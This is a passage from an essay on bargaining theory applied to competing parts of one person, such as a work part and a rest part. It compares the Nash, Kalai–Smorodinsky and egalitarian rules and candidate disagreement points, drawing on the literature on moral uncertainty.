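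A person's behaviour doesn't show whether their parts' gains are compared on a common scale. The brain has to turn competing pulls into a single action, but it could do so without first converting them into a common currency. Someone who works with breaks every day could be equalising their parts' gains at an exchange rate of 8/3, or the parts could be striking a Nash bargain, which needs no common scale. The exchange rate we infer from their behaviour may be a result of the bargain, in which case it can't also be an input.

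Some everyday comparisons don't need a common scale. After a sleepless night, we might say that the rest part cares more about today than the work part does, and mean only that today matters more than usual to the rest part but not to the work part. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, writing about moral theories, distinguish this sense of high stakes, relative to what is typical for the same theory, from one that compares theories directly.

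They also discuss ways to construct a scale by giving every theory the same spread of values across the options. For work and rest, equalising the range from worst to best multiplies the rest part's numbers by 5/3, which turns the egalitarian rule into the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Equalising the standard deviation over the three kinds of day multiplies them by about 1.76, and equal gains then mean full rest on 20% of days. But such a scale depends on which options are listed. Adding a day of dithering raises the factor to 1.83 and lowers full rest to 19%, although nobody would choose to dither. An egalitarian who adopts such a scale loses the independence and strong monotonicity that made the rule attractive.

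Another reply to Garrabrant suggests that the burden of taking an action might define the scale. We could ask how long a cold shower each part would have the person endure to get its favourite day instead of the other part's. If the work part would accept 20 minutes for its 10 units and the rest part 24 minutes for its 6, a unit is worth two minutes to the work part and four to the rest part, which gives the doubled table. This assumes that a minute of cold water is equally bad for both parts, but the rest part may hate it while the work part hardly minds.

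Even if the parts' utilities could be measured on a common scale, a person would not have to use the egalitarian rule. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) considers people dividing a resource, with utilities that measure willingness to pay on a common scale. If the division is efficient, scale invariance means that your share doesn't depend on how intensely the other person wants theirs, and he suggests we can view this as a principle of justice. A person could likewise accept that the part of them that wants rest cares twice as much as another part, and still think this shouldn't change how they spend their days.

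A bargaining rule can also use rankings alone, without numbers. de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) study a single chooser with several criteria, such as someone looking for an apartment, and their analysis also characterises a rule for two people called fallback bargaining. Each side starts with its favourite option and accepts one more at a time, in order of preference, until both accept the same one. The work part and the rest part both rank work with breaks second, so they agree on it as soon as each accepts a second option. But the result can depend on how finely we divide the options. Suppose we split full rest into a day in the park and a slightly less restful day at home, and the work part prefers the day at home to the day in the park. The day at home then ties with work with breaks, even though little about the person's situation has changed.

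### When the person discovers breaks

Now suppose the person at first knows only full work, full rest and dithering, and later discovers that they can work with breaks. Dithering remains the disagreement point. The table lists the work part's utility first.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 3) | (8, 3) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (5, 3) | (6.15, 3.69) |
| Egalitarian | (3.75, 3.75) | (4.36, 4.36) |

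The Nash rule gives the whole benefit of the discovery to the work part. This doesn't violate monotonicity, since the rest part loses nothing, but the rest part did lose in the earlier example with half-days. The case for the other two rules is that both parts should have a reason to welcome a useful discovery. If parts can influence what the person notices or tries, a rest part under the Nash rule has no reason to help find better ways of working, and in the half-day case it would do better to stop the person from finding them. This matters less if the parts are simple urges that can't look ahead.

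A defender of Nash can reply that giving the rest part more means a large loss for the work part. Moving from Nash's outcome to Kalai and Smorodinsky's raises the rest part's gain by 23% and cuts the work part's gain by 23%. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the gains, and this move lowers that product by about 5%.

The egalitarian rule shares the benefit of the discovery equally, but it leaves the work part with 4.36, less than the 5 it could have expected if a coin toss each morning had decided which part got its favourite day. Rachmilevitch discusses a condition called midpoint domination, which requires a settlement to give each party at least what it would expect from such a toss. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules always meet this condition, but the egalitarian rule does not. Without a trustworthy common scale, it is hard to justify giving the work part less than a coin toss would.

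Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule satisfies monotonicity but violates independence. The classic objection to independence, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, is that changing the most a player can get may change what the player aspires to, and so change the bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this objection has roughly as much merit for moral theories as for people. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, go further and repeat Peters and Wakker's view that there seems to be no powerful argument for independence, which mainly makes the Nash rule simple to compute.

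One reason to prefer the Nash or egalitarian rule within a single agent is that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can make the choice depend on how the person plans. It uses each part's aspiration, the most that part could get from any day the person counts as possible, including days they will never choose, such as a marathon day of work. Under this rule, someone who rules out marathon days on Sunday evening and chooses among the remaining days on Monday morning would take some full rest days, while someone who considers every option at once would take none. Under the Nash and egalitarian rules, both people would do the same thing.

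The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule may still describe how people behave, since it is not absurd that people who dwell on heroic days of work allow themselves less rest. It is harder to recommend that they do so. Independence seems a reasonable requirement for an agent that can choose how to list its own options, and monotonicity seems reasonable for parts that have to cooperate to find new ones.

A weaker version of independence is harder to reject. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who gives grants and is unsure whether animals matter morally. He is choosing between cash transfers to the poor, disease eradication and leaflets promoting veganism. A fourth applicant proposes migraine research that involves injecting rats with random chemicals. Neither of Abdullah's moral theories ranks this research above any of the other options, so it shouldn't affect his choice. All three rules satisfy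 this condition, provided that the new application doesn't change the disagreement point.

### A scale on which two principles agree

Garrabrant argues for the Nash rule without appealing to independence. He starts from a choice behind a veil of ignorance, where you have forgotten who you are and could turn out to be anyone affected. A utilitarian, in his sense, maximises the average of everyone's expected utility, weighted by the probability of being each person. An egalitarian maximises the expected utility of whoever is worst off. Three things need settling before anyone can apply both principles:

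- the probability of being each person, which acts as a weight;
- the zero point of each person's utility;
- the scale of each person's utility.

Utilitarianism needs the weights and the scales but not the zero points, since moving a zero point adds the same amount to the score of every option. Egalitarianism needs the zero points and the scales. Garrabrant thinks that we have some idea of the weights and zero points but none of the scales, and each principle gives very bad results if the scales are wrong. In his example, a utilitarian ends up giving almost everything to Cookie Monster, who gets a huge number of units of utility from each cookie. An egalitarian devotes almost everything to Oscar the Grouch, whose utility hardly rises whatever anyone does for him.

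The work and rest parts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. With equal weights and dithering as zero, the two principles recommend the following:

| Rest part's numbers multiplied by | Largest average | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | full work every day | full rest on 68% of days |
| 1 | breaks every day | full rest on 45% of days |
| 2 | breaks every day | full rest on 14% of days |
| 8/3 | breaks and full rest tie | breaks every day |
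| 4 | full rest every day | full work on 29% of days, breaks on the others |

As the rest part's utilities are scaled up, the utilitarian rule prescribes more rest and the egalitarian rule prescribes less. At a scale of 8/3, both rules can choose the Nash outcome. Narahari presents the theorem that such a scale always exists for two parties. Garrabrant proves that for any number of parts with different weights, some choice of scales makes both rules recommend the weighted Nash outcome.

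His proof starts with the weighted Nash outcome. Rescaling the parts' utilities doesn't change this outcome, so we can pick scales that make every part's utility there equal to 1. If the work part has a weight of 0.6, for example, the outcome is work with breaks, and we divide the work part's utilities by 8 and the rest part's by 3. The weighted averages are then 1 for work with breaks, 0.75 for full work and 0.8 for full rest.

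No option can give the parts an average gain above 1, weighted by their bargaining weights. The weighted Nash outcome always maximises the sum of utilities under its local weights (each part's bargaining weight divided by its gain), and when every gain is 1, these are the bargaining weights. The outcome is therefore also egalitarian, because raising one part above 1 without taking another below 1 would push the average above 1.

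Garrabrant proved in the replies that no other outcome has this property if "egalitarian" means that everyone gets equal utility. If it only means making the worst-off person as well off as possible, many outcomes can have it. In his counterexample, A can have at most 1, and B and C can have any amounts whose squares add up to at most 1. If we shrink A's scale enough, A is the worst off under nearly every division between B and C, so the egalitarian rule doesn't determine which of those divisions to choose.

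The argument assumes that the parts can use random mixtures and that some outcome gives them all more than zero. It also takes the weights and zero points as given, and for parts of one agent the zero point is the disagreement point. The fact that two principles agree on some scale is not evidence that the scale is correct. Someone with independent reason to think the doubled table was right would find that the utilitarian principle selects breaks every day and the egalitarian principle selects full rest on 14% of days. Garrabrant's theorem would give them no reason to change the table. The theorem helps most when there is no correct scale to find, which may well be the case for the parts of an agent.

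The same method can also support Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Rachmilevitch, who credits the rescaling to Harsanyi in 1959, describes a third principle, that both parties should fall equally far short of their aspirations. On the original scale, equal losses give (7.27, 3.27) and equal gains give (4.36, 4.36). If we rescale so that both aspirations are the same, equal losses and equal gains give the same outcome, which is Kalai and Smorodinsky's. He reports two theorems for two-party bargaining. Among continuous, scale-invariant rules, only Nash's always gives each party at least the smaller of what it would get from the largest total and from equal gains. If equal losses replace the largest total in that condition, the only scale-invariant rule that satisfies it is Kalai and Smorodinsky's. So Garrabrant's argument favours Nash because he chose to reconcile egalitarianism with utilitarianism,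 and someone reconciling equal gains with equal losses would reach Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule instead.

For three or more parties, no scale-invariant rule can guarantee everyone at least the smaller of their utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs on every scale. Garrabrant's theorem still holds, because it establishes only that one suitable scale exists. But the Nash outcome no longer has to lie between the utilitarian and egalitarian outcomes on every scale.

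### Paying for a concession

The two scale-invariant rules, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, may miss a large gain when one party cares far more than the other. In an example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can only divide the tokens, both rules give them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents. They would both do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice. The essay attributes the 50–50 split to a feasible set that left out such payments.

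Payments also make the choice of rule matter less. If both parties value money linearly and have enough of it to pay for any concession, the Pareto frontier is a straight line along which one party gains what the other gives up. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules then both select the outcome with the largest total value in money and divide the surplus equally. The egalitarian rule does the same if it measures gains in money.

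Suppose the person has spending money that can go on books for the work part or dinners for the rest part, and that a unit of utility is worth £10 to the work part and £20 to the rest part. A day with breaks is worth £80 to the work part and £60 to the rest part, a higher total than any other kind of day. All three rules recommend taking breaks every day and moving £10 a day from books to dinners, which leaves each part £70 better off than dithering. Without this transfer, the egalitarian rule would prescribe full rest on 14% of days at the same exchange rate.

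Readers of the essay disputed whether the equal division is fair. One pointed out that Alice would still get $500 million if she too could exchange each token for $10 million, so the proposal gives no weight to what each of them can do with a token. Another objected that utility is private and can't be compared between people, and the essay's defender replied that auctions can elicit what people would pay. Parts of one person raise a more basic problem. None of them has its own money, so what the person would pay for a day off is already a decision of the whole agent.

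The essay suggests that sub-agents could use their weights as currency instead. It draws on Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning, in which one agent serves several principals with different beliefs and gives more weight to those whose predictions turn out better. In effect, the principals bet with their influence over later decisions. The work and rest parts don't disagree about any facts, so if they traded weights, one part would get its way today and have less say tomorrow. If each part cares only about the average day, the feasible set already contains every such arrangement, so neither part gains anything new from the trade.

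Weight is also a poor unit of value, because under the Nash rule some changes in weight alter how the person spends their days and others don't. The side-payments objection is strong where both parts steadily value some separate thing, but such a thing is hard to find in a person who is only deciding how to spend a day.

### Small changes in the disagreement point

If the disagreement point is hard to determine, we might prefer a rule whose outcome isn't too sensitive to it. Kapeller and Steinerberger imagine a divorcing couple who agree to let a court decide at random who gets a vase, and then apply a bargaining rule to everything else. The court's decision moves the disagreement point slightly in a random direction. Kapeller and Steinerberger call a rule stable if neither party can expect to gain from such a move, and they show that neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is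 always stable.

In one of their examples, the first party loses an average of about 0.35ε from a shift of size ε under the Nash rule and 0.115ε² under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. For a shift of 0.01, the loss under the Nash rule is about 300 times larger. The work-and-rest example is similar. Suppose dithering is equally likely to be slightly pleasant for the rest part, worth 0.3, or slightly unpleasant, worth −0.3. When it is worth 0.3, the Nash outcome moves to (7.6, 3.15), with full rest on 5% of days. When it is worth −0.3, the outcome stays at (8, 3). The rest part therefore gains on average, even though dithering is worth zero to it on average.

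This happens because the Nash outcome is only just at the corner of the frontier. Small shifts in opposite directions would cancel out under the Nash rule if the outcome were on a straight stretch of the frontier. They do cancel out under the egalitarian rule here, because its outcome, (4.36, 4.36), is on such a stretch.

Kapeller and Steinerberger also consider what would happen if the parties kept going back to court until the disagreement point reached the frontier. They argue that any reasonable rule should give each party at least its average payoff from this process. In an example where the averages are about 0.60 and 0.63, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party 0.67, while the Nash rule gives them 1 and 0.5, which leaves one party below its average. They haven't found a case in which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails this test, but they haven't proved that there is none. This gives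 some support to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for a couple with access to a court. The parts of a person can't appeal to anyone, and if dithering just varies from day to day, the only effect is that a Nash bargainer rests slightly more than the basic calculation predicts.

A different kind of shift favours the Nash rule. Suppose the parts make their agreement the default on half of all days, so that if later talks fail, the person follows it on those days and dithers on the others. This moves the disagreement point halfway to the agreement. When the parts bargain again over the same options, they reach the same agreement as before under the Nash and egalitarian rules. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the agreement moves from (6.15, 3.69) to about (6.40, 3.60), and full rest falls from 23% of days to 20%. A person who followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and gradually turned their plans into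 habits would have to keep revising those plans.

Rachmilevitch cites de Clippel's 2007 theorem that, for two parties, only the Nash rule both gives the same outcome after this kind of shift and always gives each party at least what it would expect from the coin toss. Neither condition involves irrelevant alternatives, so someone who accepts Luce and Raiffa's point about aspirations can still have a reason to use the Nash rule.

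## What happens if parts that share a body do not agree

In most of the calculations so far, the person dithers if the parts fail to agree, and a day of dithering is worth 0 to both parts. These assumptions affect which agreements the parts will accept. They also affect each part's bargaining position because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, a party that gains little by agreeing has a stronger one.

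This advantage can overwhelm the bargaining weights. Suppose the person can only work all day or rest all day, and the work part has a weight of 0.99. If disagreement is worth 0 to both parts, the weighted Nash rule has the person work on 99% of days. If disagreement is instead worth −1,000 to the work part and 0 to the rest part, the same rule has the person rest every day. The work part then gains 1,000 from any agreement and only 10 more if the person works every day, so working barely increases its total gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the moral version of this case, in which a theory that the agent considers very unlikely determines what the agent does. They say that whether this happens in real decisions depends partly on how one identifies the disagreement point.

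Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard bargaining between moral theories as only a metaphor, so they can choose a disagreement point based on the recommendations it leads to. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe this as making the disagreement point a free variable in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025).

Choosing the disagreement point gives us too much freedom in any single decision. Someone who thinks the person should take breaks every day can get that recommendation from the Nash rule by putting the disagreement point at (0, 0), and someone who thinks the person should rest completely on half of all days can get theirs by putting it at (0, 3). We can even make all three rules select any point on the frontier by using it as the disagreement point, since every other outcome is then worse for one of the parts. The recommendations are informative only if we fix one definition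 of the disagreement point and apply it to many decisions.

If a theory predicts behaviour as a settlement between parts, its disagreement point has to be what would actually have happened without the settlement. But if the parts settle every morning, nobody observes a disagreement. Mornings of visible indecision are the best evidence available, and they may be unusual in other ways, for instance because the person slept badly. They also don't show how much each part values what the body does.

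### Stalled talks and broken talks

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes between disagreement while the parties are still talking and disagreement after the talks have ended for good. Which one to use as the disagreement point in the Nash formula depends on why the parties want to settle soon.

Suppose a house is worth £200,000 to its owner and £300,000 to a buyer, and the owner goes on living there while they haggle. The current situation continues whenever one of them rejects an offer, so it is the disagreement point. Because both dislike delay equally, they split the £100,000 surplus equally and agree on £250,000.

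Now a second buyer offers £220,000. This is an *outside option*, which the owner can take by leaving the negotiation for good. If she is free to stay or leave, the offer changes nothing, because nobody believes she will take £220,000 when she can get £250,000. If the second buyer offered £270,000 instead, the price would rise, but only to £270,000, since that is enough to keep her. So an outside option matters only if it beats the agreement the parties would have reached without it.

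The parties may instead be in a hurry because the talks could collapse, for example if the first buyer might lose his mortgage at any moment. Each rejection then risks leaving the owner with the second offer and the first buyer with nothing, so this outcome becomes the disagreement point. If the second offer is £220,000, the parties split the remaining £80,000 equally and the price is £260,000. If it is £270,000, the price is £285,000.

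A part of a person can't leave. The closest it can come is to give up and let the other part decide how the person spends the day. If the work part gives up, the person rests all day and the work part gets 0. Giving up is never better for a part than an agreement, so by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's reasoning it has no effect on the bargain.

Talks inside a person can still stall or collapse. We have assumed so far that stalling is worth nothing to either part, but putting off a decision is often mildly restful, so let a day of it be worth (0, 2). If the parts settle only because stalling wastes time, this is the disagreement point, and the Nash outcome is (5.33, 4), with full rest on a third of days. The offers in the earlier alternating-offers model approach this outcome as the loss from each round of delay shrinks. If each round reduces both parts' gains over stalling by 10%, the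 work part proposes (5.61, 3.89) and the rest part proposes (5.05, 4.11).

Suppose the person might fall asleep on the sofa while undecided, which settles the matter for the day and is worth (0, 3.5). If the rest part can make this happen at any time, it is an outside option. It changes nothing, because the rest part already gets 4 from the agreement, which is more than 3.5. If the person instead tends to fall asleep by accident, and that risk is the main reason to settle, (0, 3.5) is the disagreement point. The Nash outcome then moves to (3.33, 4.75), and full rest rises to 58% of days.

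Even a complete record of the mornings when the person was undecided would not determine the disagreement point. We would also need to know whether they make up their mind because the delay itself is bad for them or because they might lose the chance to choose. If the bargaining is only a metaphor, no time passes during it, so neither reason applies.

### The worst for every part

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the disagreement point that don't depend on what would happen if talks failed. One is the *anti-utopia point*, which assigns each part the lowest utility it gets from any option in a stated set. In the work-and-rest example, the work part gets 0 from a day of full rest and the rest part gets 0 from a day of full work, so the anti-utopia point is (0, 0).

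This point is attractive because we can read it off the options without any psychology, and because rescaling a part's utilities doesn't change what the agent does under the Nash rule. But the person could not bring it about by failing to agree, since no day is both a full day of rest and a full day of work. Earlier calculations could treat (0, 0) as a day of dithering only because the value invented for dithering happened to be (0, 0).

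The anti-utopia point also depends on bad options, which is a problem for Abdullah, the grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give his options these values:

| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

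Suppose he finds the two theories equally likely. Before the migraine researchers apply, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0). Cash transfers give the all-species theory no gain over this point, and leaflets give the humans-only theory no gain, so both options have a product of zero. Disease eradication has a product of 5 × 9 = 45. No mixture has a higher product, so the Nash rule selects disease eradication.

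The migraine application lowers the anti-utopia point to (−50, 0). Disease eradication now has a product of 65 × 9 = 585, and cash transfers have 60 × 10 = 600, so Abdullah switches to cash transfers. This is a worse outcome under the all-species theory, the same theory under which the migraine application is abhorrent. Because the starting point is so low, moving from cash transfers to disease eradication raises the all-species theory's gain by only 8%, while it lowers the humans-only theory's gain by 10%.

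Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose to fix this by taking the worst utilities on the Pareto frontier instead of among all the options. The migraine research is not on the frontier, so the disagreement point stays at (10, 0) and the money still goes to disease eradication.

This remedy works only for options that are bad according to every theory. Suppose the fourth application is not for migraine research but for a new leaflet campaign that does slightly more for animals than the old one but causes many human deaths. It is worth 20.1 to the all-species theory and −100 to the humans-only theory. Because it ranks highest on the all-species theory, it is on the frontier, and it moves the frontier's anti-utopia point to (10, −100). The old vegan leaflets now have the largest product, 10 × 100 = 1,000, against 545 for disease eradication. Abdullah therefore pays for the old leaflets because a campaign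 that is far worse for humans was added to his options.

### A lottery between the parts

Another candidate is the random-dictator point, where one part drawn by lot decides alone. With equal weights, this is the coin toss between full work and full rest, worth (5, 3).

Unlike the anti-utopia point, this disagreement point is something the agent can carry out. It also uses the weights in an obvious way and does not depend on options that no part would choose if it alone decided, such as the migraine research. In the work-and-rest example, both parts can still gain from a deal.

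The lottery is still sensitive to extreme favourites. In Abdullah's case, it is worth (15, 5) before the lethal leaflet campaign becomes an option and (15.05, −45) afterwards, and the Nash rule again switches to the old leaflets. The imaginary marathon day of work, worth (16, 0), has a less dramatic effect, moving the random-dictator point from (5, 3) to (8, 3), which is on the frontier. The parts then have nothing to bargain about, because a coin toss between a marathon and a day on the sofa is as good for each of them as working with breaks.

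Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that ties can leave the disagreement point undefined. For example, the part that wants company is equally happy with a busy office and a day of rest with friends, so if it wins the draw, nothing determines which it picks. With equal weights for the three parts, the lottery is worth (6.67, 2, 5) if it picks the office and (3.33, 4, 5) if it picks the friends. Picking the friends instead of the office halves the lottery's value to the first part and doubles it to the second.

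Using the random-dictator point with the weighted Nash rule counts the weights twice. Suppose the work part has a weight of 0.4. If the disagreement point is dithering, at (0, 0), the weighted rule prescribes full rest on 20% of days. If the disagreement point is instead a lottery with the weights as its odds, it moves to (4, 3.6), and full rest rises to 38% of days. Someone who chose 0.4 because it seemed a fair amount of influence has then given the work part less influence than they intended.

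### What the person would do anyway

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider disagreement points that the options' utilities don't determine, such as doing nothing or doing whatever would be best if the agent set morality aside.

For the work and rest parts, the stalling point at (0, 2) represents doing nothing. The person can choose it once we add stalling to the list of options, both parts can improve on it, and unattractive alternatives don't change it. It is also the most plausible description of a real person, since people put off decisions and others can observe this.

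But inaction favors the rest part. It gives that part a third of what a full day of rest would and gives the work part nothing, so the rest part starts with a bargaining advantage unrelated to how much either part should count. In other decisions the advantage can be total. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George in front of it. Doing nothing fully satisfies a moral theory that forbids pushing him. If doing nothing is also the disagreement point, that theory has nothing to gain from any other option, however little weight it has.

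An existing habit is another default. A person who has spent every free day resting for years will probably keep resting if the parts can't agree on a change, which puts the disagreement point at (0, 6). A habit is easy to observe, and using it as the default requires no judgment about what counts as doing nothing. It also fits the common idea that only a change from the status quo needs everyone's consent.

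The disagreement point (0, 6) is on the frontier. Every other outcome is worse for the rest part, so the person keeps resting every day under any of the three rules. If their habit were to work all day, at (10, 0), they would keep working every day. A bargaining theory with this disagreement point can explain why people with settled habits don't change, but not why some of them do. Anyone who followed it as advice would keep an efficient habit, however lopsided.

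Both parts can gain by bargaining away from a habit only if the habit is wasteful. Someone who alternates between full work and full rest is at (5, 3), and both of their parts could gain by replacing some of those days with break days. But the habit itself still needs an explanation. If it came from an earlier bargain, that bargain also had a disagreement point, and at some stage the person had no habit to fall back on.

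### Giving each part its own time and money

Two people who can't agree on a restaurant can eat separately. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) looks for a similar option for the parts of one agent. He divides the agent's money and time between sub-agents, each committed to one moral theory, in proportion to the agent's confidence in that theory. Each sub-agent can use its share as it likes or make deals with the others.

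Kaczmarek and colleagues formalised this idea as Moral Marketplace Theory. If there is no deal, each moral theory's share goes to whatever that theory recommends. Their first example is Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is unsure whether to follow a theory that favours deworming pills or one that favours soup kitchens. Neither side has anything to offer the other, so she splits the money in proportion to her confidence in the two theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues think many people find this response natural, and they say no existing account of moral uncertainty supports it.

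Deals become possible when pursuing one theory's goals sets back the other's. In a second example, one theory implies that Jane should fund fertility treatment because additional happy people are good, and the other implies that she should fund contraception because creating people harms them. Spending her whole fortune on a theory's favoured cause scores 10 by that theory, and spending it on the opposite cause scores −10. If each theory controls half the money, the spending cancels out and the result scores 0 by both. The Nash rule selects giving everything to malaria nets, which scores 3 by both.

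When the shares are unequal, the theory with more money may refuse to spend everything on malaria nets. If the fertility theory controls 70% of the fortune, it gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 when the two theories spend separately, which is more than malaria nets offer. Plant thinks the two may spend separately when one has far more money. But in Jane's case both can do better, because whenever a pound for fertility cancels out a pound for contraception, both theories would rather spend those two pounds on malaria nets. With a 70–30 split, the Nash rule gives about 34% of the money to fertility treatment and the rest to malaria nets.

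For work and rest, each part could control half of the days. The work part would work all day on its days and the rest part would rest all day on the others, which gives (5, 3), the same point as the lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that their disagreement point differs from the ones Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered. It does differ as a plan of action, because splitting a donation is not the same as tossing a coin for the whole sum. But when each part's utility rises in proportion to the time or money spent as it wants, as in Jane's second example, the two plans are worth the same to every part, so a bargaining rule gives the same result with either as the disagreement point.

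Dividing the resources and tossing a coin for control of them give different disagreement points when half the resources produce more or less than half the result. If the work part controlled every morning and the rest part every afternoon, the disagreement point would depend on how much a half-day of each is worth to the two parts. In the earlier variant, where a half-day of each was worth (5, 4.5), dividing the day would suit the rest part much better than the coin toss. By contrast, Plant observes that someone who splits a career between two fields is unlikely to get far in either, so a half chance of the whole career might be better by each theory's standards than half of it for certain.

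The shares also replace the bargaining weights. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the ordinary Nash rule without exponents, and a more credible theory does better because its share is larger. This avoids counting the weights twice, but it gives a different result from using them as exponents. If the work part controls 40% of the days, the outcome is (5.2, 4.05), with full rest on 35% of days. When the 0.4 is an exponent and dithering is the disagreement point, full rest is on 20% of days.

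#### Choices that don't divide

Some decisions, such as whether to push someone in front of a trolley, can't be divided between theories. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals the agent's confidence in it. The theories can make deals before the draw. If they don't reach one, the winning theory decides, so the disagreement point is the random-dictator point.

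Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example in which 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. Blocking one shaft saves every animal in it but kills every animal in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. You give equal credence to a theory on which all the animals count the same and one on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. With the first theory's utility listed first, saving the giraffes is worth (10, 10), saving the canaries (20, 5) and blocking neither shaft (18, 9). (They give (16, 8) for the last option, which doesn't match the number of animals saved but leads to the same choice.) An even lottery between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries is worth (15, 7.5), so blocking neither shaft is better on both theories, and it is the Nash outcome.

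If we instead treat your pile of bricks as a resource and give half to each theory, you partly block both shafts and every animal dies, for a payoff of (0, 0). The Nash outcome is the same, but the disagreement point is now the worst possible result rather than a reasonable gamble. Kaczmarek and colleagues call literally dividing the bricks absurd and treat the case as a choice between separate options. Someone has to decide whether a case involves a divisible resource or separate options before applying the bargaining theory, and a free day could be treated as either.

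In the trolley case, no deal is possible, so someone with 10% confidence in a theory that favors pushing George has to push him with 10% probability. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this result, which one of them finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to let the theories bargain as if a random draw would decide the outcome, and then choose the option that had the best chance of winning, so George is not pushed.

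#### Who owns what

A resource share is a sensible disagreement point only if the parts are entitled to their shares. When the parts are moral theories, the agent's degrees of confidence at least supply the numbers, although one might expect an account of moral uncertainty to explain why a theory that is 40% likely should control 40% of the money, rather than assume it. Work and rest are not hypotheses that might be true, so the agent has no degree of confidence in either to convert into a number of days.

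Ownership also needs enforcement. Suppose the part that wants rest owns Sundays, but on Sunday morning the urge to work is stronger. Plant considers whether the stronger part could overpower the other. He imagines someone choosing between meat and salad who is 60% confident that both are fine and 40% confident that eating meat is seriously wrong. The permissive theory could insist on the meat. Plant argues that it would do better to concede the salad and ask for something in return, because otherwise the stricter theory would refuse to cooperate when the permissive theory later wanted something from it.

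This reply works only if the stricter theory will later control something it can withhold. Plant effectively states this condition when he supposes that sub-agents are entitled to a share of present and future resources. A work part that can expect to lose every contest has nothing to withhold, so the disagreement point is closer to (0, 6) than to (5, 3).

Scott Garrabrant has made a related suggestion, which is to base the zero point on boundaries. Most people have a rough idea of where one person's domain ends and another's begins, and zero could be what each person gets if everybody stays within their own. This often gives a clear answer for separate people, since somebody who takes your wallet has crossed your boundary and somebody who declines to trade with you hasn't. Inside one person, a boundary would have to divide time, money or something else the parts share. If it separates working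 days from rest days, the disagreement point is (5, 3) again, but a different boundary could put it almost anywhere.

### The share of the whole household

The candidates so far deal with what happens inside the agent when its parts disagree. *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2020) looks outside the agent, at how to divide goods among several families when the members of each family must share the same bundle. For example, a couple and their children get one garden and one kitchen between them, whatever each of them would have preferred.

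The *fair share* is the bundle that every family would get from an equal division. In the model, one way for a family to reconcile its members' tastes is Nash bargaining with the fair share as the disagreement point (which the model calls the outside option). The family maximises the product of its members' utility gains over the fair share. This product can't reliably rank bundles that leave some members without a gain, because two losses multiply to a positive number. The family compares those bundles by how its worst-off member fares, then the next worst-off, and so on.

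Bade and Segal-Halevi note that a family of this kind is formally the same as a single agent who looks at the options through several frames, for instance at different points in time. So we can replace the husband and wife with a work part and a rest part of one person. Suppose this person and a sibling inherit a library and a set of garden furniture. The whole library would be worth 10 to the work part, and all of the furniture would be worth 6 to the rest part. If half of either is worth half as much, splitting both equally between the siblings gives the work part 5 and the rest part 3.

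This proposal differs from the others because the fair share is one bundle for the whole person, which both parts must share because they share a body. Nothing has to be divided between them. The fair share is feasible by construction, and Bade and Segal-Halevi prove that there is always an efficient division that leaves every member of every family at least as well off as the fair share would.

In one example, a couple and two single people divide three units of each of two goods. The husband prefers one good and the wife prefers the other, and each single has the same tastes as one of the spouses. The fair share is one unit of each good. An efficient division in which nobody envies anybody gives the couple about 1.04 units of each, because each spouse would otherwise envy the single who shares their tastes. Both spouses therefore do slightly better than they would with the fair share.

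But Bade and Segal-Halevi's disagreement point, the fair share, suits a divided person who is negotiating with other people, and doesn't help with a dispute that is entirely internal. If nobody else has a claim on a person's free day, their share is the whole day, which doesn't settle how to spend it.

### Comparing the candidates

This table compares the candidates that have definite coordinates in the work-and-rest example. An option is dominated if another option is at least as good for every part and better for at least one, as is the case with the migraine research.

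| Disagreement point | Utilities | Can the person do it? | Can both parts gain? | Can a dominated option move it? | Does it divide control in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, all options | (0, 0) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Anti-utopia, frontier only | (0, 0) | no | yes | no | no |
| Random dictator, equal weights | (5, 3) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Stalling | (0, 2) | yes | yes | no | no |
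| Habit of resting | (0, 6) | yes | no | no | no |
| Half the days each | (5, 3) | yes | yes | no | yes |

Whether the disagreement point must be feasible depends on what the theory is for. If the theory is meant to predict behaviour, the person must be able to reach the disagreement point, which rules out both anti-utopia points unless some real day happens to have the same value. If the theory is meant to give advice, the disagreement point is only a baseline for measuring gains, so an impossible point works just as well.

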